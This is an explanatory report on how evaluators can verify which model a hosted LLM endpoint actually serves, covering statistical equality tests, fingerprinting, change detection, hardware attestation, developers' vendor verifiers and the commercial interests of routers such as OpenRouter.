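A provider's absence from OpenRouter's list of endpoints doesn't prove that it has withdrawn a model. Seven of the DeepSeek V4 Flash providers with scores on Moustafa's September board, including Nebius and Mancer, were missing from the list that day. But Mancer answered Moustafa's requests in a separate test on the same date.

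Evaluators can check whether any provider on Hugging Face serves a model before they plan a rerun. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* describes a status field that is "warm" if a provider serves the model and undefined otherwise. An undefined status doesn't show when the last provider left or whether the model ever had one.

Saved weights make it possible to rerun a test after every provider has dropped the model:

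| | Rerun on a hosted endpoint | Rerun from saved weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | While a provider offers the model | While someone keeps the files |
| Weights and template | Whatever the provider now uses | The same, if the version hash matches |
| Engine | Whatever the provider now uses | The same, if the evaluator saved it and it still runs |
| Hardware | Chosen by the provider | Any suitable GPUs, with some numerical noise |
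| Computing cost of eight GPQA Diamond runs, from the earlier examples | About \$79 | About \$44, plus storage and labour |

Storing the model is cheap compared with running the test. At \$0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping the 865 GB of DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about \$17 a month. The inference engine may be harder to preserve, because old software doesn't always run on new GPUs.

A rerun from saved weights may not reproduce an old hosted score. The original provider may have used a faulty template, or extra software such as the component that kept Moonshot's tool calls valid. If the new score is ten points higher, the evaluator learns that the old one probably understated the model's ability, but may never find out why. Empty answers or malformed tool calls in the original responses would suggest that the service was at fault. With a closed model, outsiders have no weights to save,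 so they can't rerun the test once the developer retires the model.

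## Can an outsider tell which model an endpoint is serving?

An outsider can usually tell when an endpoint is serving a completely different model, and the check often costs less than a dollar. Quantization is harder to detect, especially at 8 bits. Even a clear difference in the output isn't enough to identify the cause, because a swapped model, an edited template and a hidden prompt all change the text.

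Comparing single answers doesn't work, since the same endpoint can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor has to compare distributions instead. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a trusted reference copy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the endpoint does. The test starts from the assumption that

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every test prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

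and rejects it if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the assumption is true.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version that needs only text. They took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, asked for a continuation of each, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from both the endpoint and the reference. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions where both have the same token:

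$$k(y, y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

A function like this, which scores the similarity of two strings, is called a string kernel. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}(\text{reference, reference}) + \overline{k}(\text{endpoint, endpoint}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{reference, endpoint})$$

where $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity over pairs of different answers. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero.

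Suppose the only prompt asks for a colour and a fruit. The reference returns "red apple" twice and "green apple" once, and the endpoint returns "red pear" twice and "green pear" once.

| Pairs | Matching words | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three within the reference | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 |
| Three within the endpoint | 2, 1, 1 | 4/3 |
| Nine between the two | One match in five pairs, none in four | 5/9 |

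The MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 5/9 = 14/9, or about 1.56. To check whether that is unusual, the auditor pools the six answers and splits them into two groups of three in every possible way. There are 20 ways, and only the true split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 1.56. The next highest value is 0.44. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is not significant by the usual 5% standard even though the two sets have no fruit in common. With three answers per side, the p-value can never be lower. With ten per side, there are 184,756 splits, so a computer tries a random selection of them.

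In simulations with five open-weight models, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 different models, the test always told them apart, except for some pairs of Llama models, which it distinguished about three-quarters of the time.

### Llama in 2024, GLM and DeepSeek in 2026

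In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models against the weights Meta released. Eleven failed: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed at the 1% significance level from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights in at least half of ten trials, so chance would explain very few of these failures. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than \$1.

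All four of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The results are now out of date, since providers have had more than two years to change their software and most have switched to newer models.

collectgarbage used the same software for the text comparison in the August 2026 audit of 4-bit endpoints. The two FP4 endpoints for GLM-5.2 were at distances of 0.065 and 0.051 from Z.ai's, both significant. The distance between them was 0.031, with a p-value of 6%, so they only narrowly passed as identical to each other. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, no distance exceeded 0.025 and none was significant.

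The DeepSeek result is weak evidence that those endpoints are identical. Each comparison used 140 answers across 80 prompts, or fewer than two per prompt, and the test only compares answers to the same prompt. The answers were up to 512 tokens long, ten times the length in Gao and colleagues' main simulations, which may partly compensate for having so few. The audit also used the developers' own APIs as references, so it shows whether an endpoint behaves like the developer's service, not whether it runs the published weights.

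### One answer per prompt

A provider could notice an auditor who asks the same question ten times, because customers rarely do that. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the endpoint 100 prompts from real conversations, each only once. The auditor runs the reference model locally and collects 100 answers to each prompt.

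The method scores each answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference model. A token has rank 1 if it was the model's top choice and rank 50 if it was the fiftieth, and the score is the average logarithm of these ranks. For each prompt, the auditor then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores. A score higher than 83 of them is at about the 83rd percentile. If the endpoint runs the same model, the percentiles for the 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The auditor checks this with a standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test.

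Zhu and colleagues also simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a quantized model. The table gives the detection rate averaged over shares of diverted requests from 0% to 100%. A test that could not tell the two models apart would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
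| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither method could detect 8-bit versions reliably. Gao and colleagues detected them more successfully, but they used more and longer answers. Detection also depends on the model. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B almost perfectly in Gao and colleagues' data but did no better than guessing on the 8B model.

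On live services, the rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Novita in 99% of trials and at Nebius in 96%. The MMD test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, but the rank test rarely did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so the characters no longer matched. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

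### Token probabilities and near-ties

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens as well as the text, which gives much more information than a single sampled word. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the logarithms of the probabilities. Because numerical noise makes these values fluctuate, they average them over several requests and then compare the averages from two periods.

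In experiments with a method that detects model changes from the probabilities an endpoint returns, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time (an AUC of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing). Model Equality Testing reached 0.670 on the same changes, which were fine-tuning, added noise and removal of some weights, but not quantization. Hourly monitoring would cost \$0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with \$146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned the probabilities the method needs.

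More than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints turned up 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a month-long evaluation would have about a 7% chance of encountering one. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, does this from text alone. The method looks for prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token, like "know" and "have" in the earlier example. At temperature zero, rounding errors make an unchanged endpoint keep switching between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the endpoint then gives the same token every time. With five such prompts and three answers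 to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost \$2.20 a year.

The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, they detected eight lasting changes. According to Together AI's public changelog, one of these occurred because the company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Evaluators who hadn't read the changelog would have published the replacement model's score under Mistral 7B's name.

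Both methods compare an endpoint's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so they don't need a reference copy. They show that something changed, but not what, and they can't establish whether the endpoint was running the right model at the start.

### One-word fingerprints

Language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time in one test, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used such habits to identify 165 models by asking ten questions, on topics such as numbers, colours and animals, in four languages. Collecting all the answers cost \$34.

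Bruckner measures the distance between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

$H$ is the entropy in bits, a measure of how varied the answers are. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the mixture has an entropy of 0.81 and the two models have entropies of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the distance is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

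With the full set of questions, the test can wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of substitutes. With about 120 requests, both rates rise to 10.6%. Even the lower rate produces many false positives if substitution is rare. Suppose 5% of endpoints serve the wrong model. At 7.3%, the test would flag 4.6% of all endpoints correctly and 6.9% wrongly, so only 40% of the flagged endpoints would be serving the wrong model.

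The median distance between different providers of the same model was 0.23, compared with 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models. Bruckner set the threshold for an anomaly at the distance that separates the closest 5% of different-model pairs from the rest, and ten of 34 pairs of providers exceeded it. This shows that the ten pairs differ more than the closest 5% of different-model pairs, not that they differ more than two distinct models typically do, as Bruckner claims.

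Fingerprints can also suggest which model is behind an endpoint. Bruckner's method assigned 59.5% of models to the right family, compared with 18.4% by chance. But heavy training can hide a model's origins. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models, built from Llama 3.3, looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model. The method excludes models that always reason before answering.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that uses five multiple-choice questions and 250 requests, and costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents. The audit combines the five results into one p-value, and can estimate which known model replaced the advertised one and for what share of requests. The paper reports high detection rates for full substitution across 240 pairs of models, but its estimates of the substitute and its share of requests come from simulations.

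| Method | Requests to the endpoint | Access needed | Can it separate quantization from a different model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | Text from the endpoint and a reference | Not directly, though different models usually give larger distances |
| Rank-based test | 100 | Text from the endpoint, and a reference run locally | No |
| Token probabilities | 10 at each date | Endpoint must return probabilities | No |
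| Near-tied tokens | 15, after a search for prompts | Text at temperature zero | No |
| One-word fingerprints | About 120 | Text from the endpoint and a reference | It can suggest a different model, but Bruckner didn't test quantization separately |
| Multiple-choice fingerprints | 250 | Text from the endpoint and references | It can name a known substitute |

### False alarms, mixtures and recognised tests

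Harmless differences can trigger a false alarm. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of Nvidia GPU, the tests should have flagged about 5% of trials, but the MMD test flagged 8% to 14% and the rank test 6% to 9%. Settings can matter much more than hardware. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to an endpoint's configuration caused some models to be rejected. In the earlier experiment with hidden system prompts, two existing tests wrongly flagged the genuine model more than half the time.

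A dishonest provider could make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. If it sends a share $q$ of requests to another model with distribution $S$, customers receive

$$Q = (1-q)P + qS, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q - P = q(S-P)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a squared distance, so when a provider uses a substitute model for a share $q$ of the answers, the MMD is $q^2$ times what it would be under full substitution. If the share is a tenth, the MMD falls to 1%, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution. The benchmark score also changes less. If the substitute would score 20 points lower, using it for a tenth of the questions lowers the score by only two points.

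A provider might also recognise the test. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that a provider could store a public list of audit questions, then send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Hourly requests for one token after the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions each time, but hasn't tested whether the fingerprints would still work. Ordinary prompts, like those in the rank test, are harder to recognise, though Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their method against a provider that knows how it works.

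Public benchmarks have the same weakness. A provider that can recognise an audit question can also recognise a GPQA Diamond question, and could serve the genuine model for both. The benchmark score would then measure the genuine model's performance rather than that of the service customers get.

### Different doesn't mean worse

Gao and colleagues compared the distances they measured between endpoints with gaps in accuracy on a set of programming problems. Distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps ($R^2$ = 0.392). Sometimes two endpoints were far apart because both were failing in different ways. Wu and colleagues at Tencent found little connection between their own measures of deviation and GPQA Diamond scores across seven DeepSeek routes. On the routes that deviated most, Terminal-Bench pass rates did fall for tasks that needed more output, but seven routes are too few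 to establish a pattern.

A difference also isn't evidence of dishonesty. The missing space on Hugging Face's service was probably a bug, and Together AI announced its redirect. An evaluator who detects a difference has reason to check the template, settings and changelog before accusing the provider.

Passing a test is limited evidence too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing Model Equality Testing doesn't guarantee that an endpoint serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Wu and colleagues note that an endpoint can match the reference on short text and still fail at tool calls or long contexts. A test that uses one-word answers wouldn't detect a broken parser or a low output cap.

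### The missing reference copy

Most of these tests need trusted answers for comparison, and getting the model running is harder than generating the answers. A busy server can generate 250 answers of 50 tokens, or 12,500 tokens in total, in seconds. But Wu and colleagues cite Kimi K2's official guide, which lists 16 GPUs as the smallest setup for a 128,000-token context on H200 or H20 chips. At the \$4 per GPU-hour used earlier, that costs \$64 an hour, and the evaluator also pays for the time spent loading the weights and checking the template. An evaluator who can afford that could run the benchmark on the same server and wouldn't need to audit a provider.

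Evaluators could share the cost of producing reference answers, because one careful run can supply many audits. Gao and colleagues released a million answers from five models, and Miao and colleagues reuse stored fingerprints. Someone would still have to produce a new reference set for each model. Answers from the developer's API are a cheaper but less certain substitute.

### Proof from the provider

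Providers could offer stronger evidence than the model's output by using hardware attestation. A protected area of the processor computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker and compares the hash with one computed from the published files. Unlike a statistical test, this can identify the exact weights. If the signature covers every answer, the provider also can't pass by recognising test questions.

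Most of the burden falls on the provider, which needs suitable chips and has to accept some encryption overhead. It also has to let outsiders inspect its serving software, because they can learn little from a hash of secret code. Each software update produces a new hash to check. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, note that this kind of access can conflict with privacy and trade secrets. They propose a watermark in the model's reasoning summaries instead, but that also needs the provider's participation.

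Mathematical proofs of each computation would avoid relying on the chip maker, but they are slow to generate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite one system that takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a form of proof-based auditing that takes less computation. Alternatively, the provider can send a compressed record of the model's internal values for an auditor to check against a reference copy. With such records, *DiFR* (2025) detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens. It needs about 300 if the auditor has only the text and the random seed used to generate it.

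None of this guarantees a valid benchmark score. A provider could prove that it runs Kimi K2's exact weights on unmodified vLLM and still load the original template, which lost most of the tool calls.

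## Who checks the providers, and what interests do they have?

An evaluator who can't afford to run a reference copy of the model can look up someone else's comparison of providers. Developers, routers and benchmarking firms publish such comparisons, and most of these publishers either compete or do business with the providers they compare.

### Moonshot's test of tool calls

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider of Kimi K2 and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures whether a provider's copy of the model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's, and what share of the provider's tool calls have a valid structure.

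For the first measure, let $TP$ be the number of requests on which both call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the provider does, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot does. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In November 2025, Moonshot's API called a tool on 1,958 of the requests with K2 Thinking, and the provider Chutes did so on 3,657. Moonshot gives Chutes an F1 score of 68.1%, which implies that they agreed on about 1,912 calls. Precision is therefore 1,912 / 3,657 = 52.3%, and recall is 1,912 / 1,958 = 97.6%:

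$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.523 \times 0.976}{0.523 + 0.976} \approx 0.681$$

Chutes made nearly all the tool calls that Moonshot made, plus about 1,700 others. An endpoint that called a tool on every request would have scored 65.7%, so Chutes' 68.1% is a very poor result.

Random sampling keeps even a perfect copy from scoring 100%. When Moonshot ran its own API repeatedly, the average F1 score was 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for the older K2 0905. At 76%, two runs with 1,958 calls each would disagree on about 940 of the 4,000 requests. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 73% for K2 Thinking and 80% for K2 0905. The table shows some of the results from November 15, 2025:

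| Provider or engine | K2 0905, F1 | K2 0905, valid calls | K2 Thinking, F1 | K2 Thinking, valid calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | Pass | 99.8% | Pass | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 100% | Pass | 86.9% |
| Novita | Pass | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | Pass | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.0% |
| AtlasCloud | Pass | 72.4% | Pass | 95.7% |
| Together | Pass | 72.0% | Pass | 84.6% |
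| vLLM | Pass | 76.0% | Pass | 87.2% |
| SGLang | Pass | 73.1% | Pass | 95.5% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | Not listed | Not listed |

Groq's results show why the test needs both measures. All its calls were valid, but it made only 1,042, compared with 1,274 from Moonshot's API. It also often made them on different requests than Moonshot's API did.

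On K2 0905, six entries, including the two engines, had between 72% and 76% valid calls, while seven had at least 96%. The providers in the lower group may have run an unmodified engine. Moonshot advises providers to add guided encoding. This software restricts which tokens the model can generate, as Moonshot's own Enforcer does, so a high share of valid calls can reflect the added software as much as a faithful copy of the model.

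The test also had a flaw that affected only Moonshot's competitors. Some requests contained malformed tool identifiers, which Moonshot's API renamed but other hosts' software did not. Moonshot disclosed the flaw and corrected the identifiers in a later version.

### Six checks for Kimi endpoints

Tool calls are only one of the things that can go wrong, so in April 2026 Kimi released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6. It has six parts:

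| Check | Failure it should expose |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-verification | The endpoint doesn't enforce the right limits on temperature, top-p and other settings |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Broken image handling, found within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions with varied images) | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Cache bugs and quantization damage that short answers hide |
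| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or with the wrong structure |
| SWE-Bench | Faults that show up when an agent works through a whole coding task |

An endpoint has to pass pre-verification before the other tests start. Kimi hasn't published its SWE-Bench test because the test depends on a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code), so outsiders can run only five of the six tests.

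Kimi's own API scored 91.0% on OCRBench, 78.8% on MMMU Pro and 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs. If another provider's AIME average over 32 runs were more than about one point lower, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test allows 98,304 tokens per answer, so it should also reveal a low output cap.

Kimi also works with the developers of the inference engines vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix faults at their source, and gives providers early access to models so they can test their systems before release. Early access could prevent many launch faults, but it also lets Kimi influence which providers look good in launch week. Kimi promised a public leaderboard of providers, but the announcement included scores only for Kimi's own API.

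### Tests from other developers

MiniMax used Moonshot's F1 measure in its own verifier and added checks for particular faults. One looks for responses that contain reasoning but no answer or tool call. Another checks whether the provider has reordered the fields in a tool's description, which can confuse the model. A third checks whether the model answers in the right language, which depends partly on top-k, a setting that limits sampling to the $k$ most likely tokens. MiniMax's own copy of M2.1 on vLLM passed this check 90% of the time with the setting and 60% without it. The scores mostly move in steps of ten points, which suggests the check uses very few prompts.

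The clearest failure was GMICloud's endpoint for M2.1 in January 2026. Although the test software allowed up to ten attempts per request, 16% of requests never succeeded. If failures were independent, each attempt would have had to fail 83% of the time to produce that result. The endpoint more likely rejected certain requests every time they were sent.

MiniMax says a correct deployment should produce at least 98% valid tool calls. Its own service fell short of that with M2.1 in January (96.6%) and M2.5 in February (97.3%), while another provider, Infini-AI, reached 100% with M2.1. In April, MiniMax stopped using its own API as the reference and instead gave each request a fixed label for whether the model should call a tool. This is fairer because MiniMax's own service can now fail too, but the results published since then cover only that service.

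According to Willison (2025), OpenAI also added a compatibility test to the public files for its open-weight gpt-oss models so that providers could check details such as their tool-calling templates. Llama Stack, a software project from Meta, has a test suite that covers chat, images, structured output and tool calls at providers including Fireworks, Together, Groq and Cerebras. The suite checks whether an interface works as expected, so a heavily compressed model could still pass. Z.ai doesn't seem to have published a comparable test.

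Evaluators who don't sell a developer's models can reuse its tests. For example, EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* adapts MiniMax's checks for a general evaluation toolkit.

### Why a router grades its suppliers

In October 2025, OpenRouter introduced "exacto" endpoints, which sent requests only to selected providers. According to *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), a provider had to be among the best at producing valid tool calls, call tools about as often as other hosts of the model, and not be frequently blocked by customers. Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, says the company had checked billions of real tool calls. To make the comparison fairer, it gave large customers less weight and compared providers within single apps.

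OpenRouter picked the providers for five models by hand, so the lists went out of date. In March 2026, it began choosing providers automatically for all requests with tools. Oliva reports in *Auto Exacto* that the share of GLM-5 requests with a faulty tool call then fell by 88%, from about 8% to 1%. If errors were independent, an agent that made 50 such requests would avoid faulty calls entirely 1.5% of the time at the old rate and 61% at the new one. OpenRouter was measuring its own product over a few days, but a reduction of that size would matter a great deal to anyone running an agent benchmark.

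The current version uses speed, the rate of faulty tool calls, and scores on GPQA Diamond and τ²-Bench Airline. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation, each benchmark run sends all its requests to one endpoint. By default, a run goes through GPQA Diamond ten times but the airline test only once. OpenRouter takes the median score of a model's endpoints over about the first 21 days of testing and sets a threshold two standard deviations below it. Endpoints that score below the threshold move down the list.

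The threshold then stays fixed, which could be a weakness if testing begins at launch. Suppose several providers have bugs during those three weeks, so the median is 80% and the standard deviation is six points. The threshold is then 68%. If providers later fix the bugs and the median rises to 88%, an endpoint that still scores 70% will pass.

OpenRouter has commercial reasons to publish scores by provider. Customers who get broken tool calls may blame the router, and differences between providers give customers a reason to use a router. Public scores also put pressure on providers, who stand to lose traffic. But OpenRouter has to stay on good terms with providers. In 2025, Clark said OpenRouter would share benchmark results with them privately and hold back its full tool-call data while they had a chance to improve. OpenRouter now shows benchmark scores and tool-call error rates on each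 model's page.

OpenRouter's fee doesn't directly favour any provider. Payments Dive reports that OpenRouter charges 5.5% on purchases of credit, so it earns \$55 on \$1,000 of credit, whichever providers the customer uses. However, Oliva acknowledges that routing by quality may favour providers that cost a bit more. If the average price rose by 20% and customers sent the same requests, they would need \$1,200 of credit, and OpenRouter would earn \$66. The higher price may well be worth paying, but OpenRouter would earn more even if it weren't.

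### Do these interests distort the results?

Moonshot has the most obvious conflict of interest. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announces new results for other providers and then promotes the official API, citing an Andon Labs test as confirmation that the API gives "a major performance boost" for tool calls. Moonshot also chose a measure that treats its own API as correct by definition, so another host would get a lower F1 score if its copy of the model made better decisions about when to use tools.

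The results don't look like a simple attempt to discredit competitors, though. Fireworks got full marks for valid calls on both models, and most providers passed on F1. Moonshot published its code and half of the test requests, so providers can check their own results. The test also helped find the faults in vLLM that had made most of Kimi K2's tool calls fail, and the fixes benefit everyone who runs vLLM.

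The organisations that compare providers also depend on each other. OpenRouter worked with Artificial Analysis on a comparison of DeepSeek V3.1 providers, and it donated credits to Epoch AI. A firm that sells benchmark data may have some of the providers it ranks as customers. OpenRouter built its benchmark software on OpenBench, which comes from Groq, one of the providers it ranks. There is no sign that Groq gained from this, and OpenRouter changed at least one part of the software. According to its documentation, OpenBench's version of GPQA Diamond always puts the correct answer at B, which would inflate the score of a model that tends to pick B when unsure, so OpenRouter shuffles the answers differently.

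Open code and test data make this kind of error much easier to find, whoever runs the test. The Endpoint Accuracy Index is useful for the same reason, since Artificial Analysis publishes the commands behind its reference copies. Undisclosed choices about which providers to test, and when, are harder for outsiders to check.

### New owners for OpenRouter and Hugging Face

Stripe now owns OpenRouter. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) dates the agreement to August 19. *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026) puts the price above \$7 billion. Stripe (2026) announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase and described OpenRouter as a neutral platform.

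OpenRouter promised in August to keep every model "on equal footing" and said this commitment "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company". It also said only the user's interests would determine routing. Stripe says its customers include the vast majority of companies building with AI, which probably means some of the providers that OpenRouter ranks. A provider could therefore supply one part of the company and be a customer of another. OpenRouter's promise covers this in principle, but the announcement doesn't mention any outside body that would check it.

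In September, Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about \$12.9 billion. The purchase isn't complete. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that developers would remain free to choose their models, clouds, inference providers and chips, and that they wouldn't need Nvidia hardware to use Hugging Face. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) compared these promises with Nvidia's filing to the US financial regulator. In the filing, Nvidia says that the platform will stay open, that users can upload and download what they choose, and that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips. The filing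 doesn't include the promise that Nvidia hardware won't be required.

DW reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNBC the aim was to keep running an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano gave a commercial reason to expect this when he said that attracting more developers depends on trust and on letting them run models wherever they want, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*.

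Nvidia could still influence evaluation without breaking any of these promises. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) describes a concern that developers will build their models for Nvidia hardware if that makes them easiest to launch on Hugging Face. Providers that use other chips might then have more bugs to fix at launch and score lower in early tests. Nvidia also publishes its own open-weight models, so it would own a site that helps people evaluate its models alongside its competitors'. Huang says the company can help Hugging Face with model evaluation. For now, OpenRouter, and therefore Stripe, controls the routing of language-model requests from Hugging Face.

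### The providers' side

Clark says OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its providers has ever deliberately reduced a model's quality. He says providers work hard to cut costs and their changes have occasionally made results worse, but they respond quickly when OpenRouter reports a problem. OpenRouter depends on these companies, so it has an interest in defending them, but it also has access to far more data than most outsiders. Direct replies from providers are rarer, though a Microsoft engineer did explain Azure's low score on gpt-oss-120b.

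Some faults are already in the files that providers download. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user reports differences between the template published with gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's own specification. A provider that used the published file unchanged would have passed those differences on to every customer. The K2 results are stronger evidence. On K2 0905, the vLLM and SGLang engines both produced invalid calls about a quarter of the time, so a provider could install standard software correctly and still do badly.

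Oliva blames tool-call parsers more often than quantization, and says OpenRouter hasn't seen a measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone. Providers can test the parser that comes with their engine before selling access, but demand peaks at launch, so they are under pressure to offer a new model immediately. Moonshot had code for vLLM and SGLang ready on the day it released Kimi K2, but getting everything working still took weeks.

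Providers' scores often converge after a model's launch. Artificial Analysis' first widely shared chart for gpt-oss-120b used data from August 11, 2025, six days after the model's release. By September, according to Clark, most of the providers on OpenRouter had similar scores. Differences were also small in the comparison of DeepSeek V3.1, where DeepInfra, the only provider running that model in 4 bits, did about as well as the others.

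However, providers' results don't always improve as a model ages. When Moonshot tested both K2 models on the same day, K2 0905 had the lowest shares of valid calls, although it was about ten weeks old and K2 Thinking was about a week old. MiniMax's results are mixed too. Between its M2 test in December and its M2.5 test in February, the share of requests that succeeded rose from 90.7% to 100% at AtlasCloud but fell from 100% to 96.3% at Fireworks. Google Vertex and Together AI still had low accuracy scores for gpt-oss-120b fifteen months after its release, which launch-week pressure can't explain.

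## How can an evaluator get a valid score from a hosted model?

An evaluator can catch many of an endpoint's faults before the main run with checks that cost as little as \$20. Published results seldom include enough detail to tell how many evaluators run such checks.

### What evaluators report now

Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers that five leading machine-learning and language conferences accepted between 2023 and 2025. With a language model's help, they picked out 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves, and looked for any record of the serving engine:

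| What readers get | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code with a list of the software it needs | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code without such a list | 1,778 | 20% |
| No usable code, but the text names the engine | 1,000 | 11% |
| No usable code and no named engine | 1,717 | 19% |
| Code or a project page outside GitHub, not inspected | 663 | 7% |

Pape and colleagues conclude that papers rarely report the engine, but their counts support a weaker claim. In 54% of the papers they surveyed, a reader can find the engine's name or might work it out from a software list, though such a list can omit version numbers. The survey also left out hosted models, for which reporting is probably worse because customers seldom know which engine a provider runs.

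Evaluators also often don't report the limits they set. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, mostly developers' release posts, system cards and leaderboards. They found no stated token budget in 42 of them, no time limit in 47 and no number of attempts per task in 34. They found no turn cap in 57, but some of those evaluators may not have set one.

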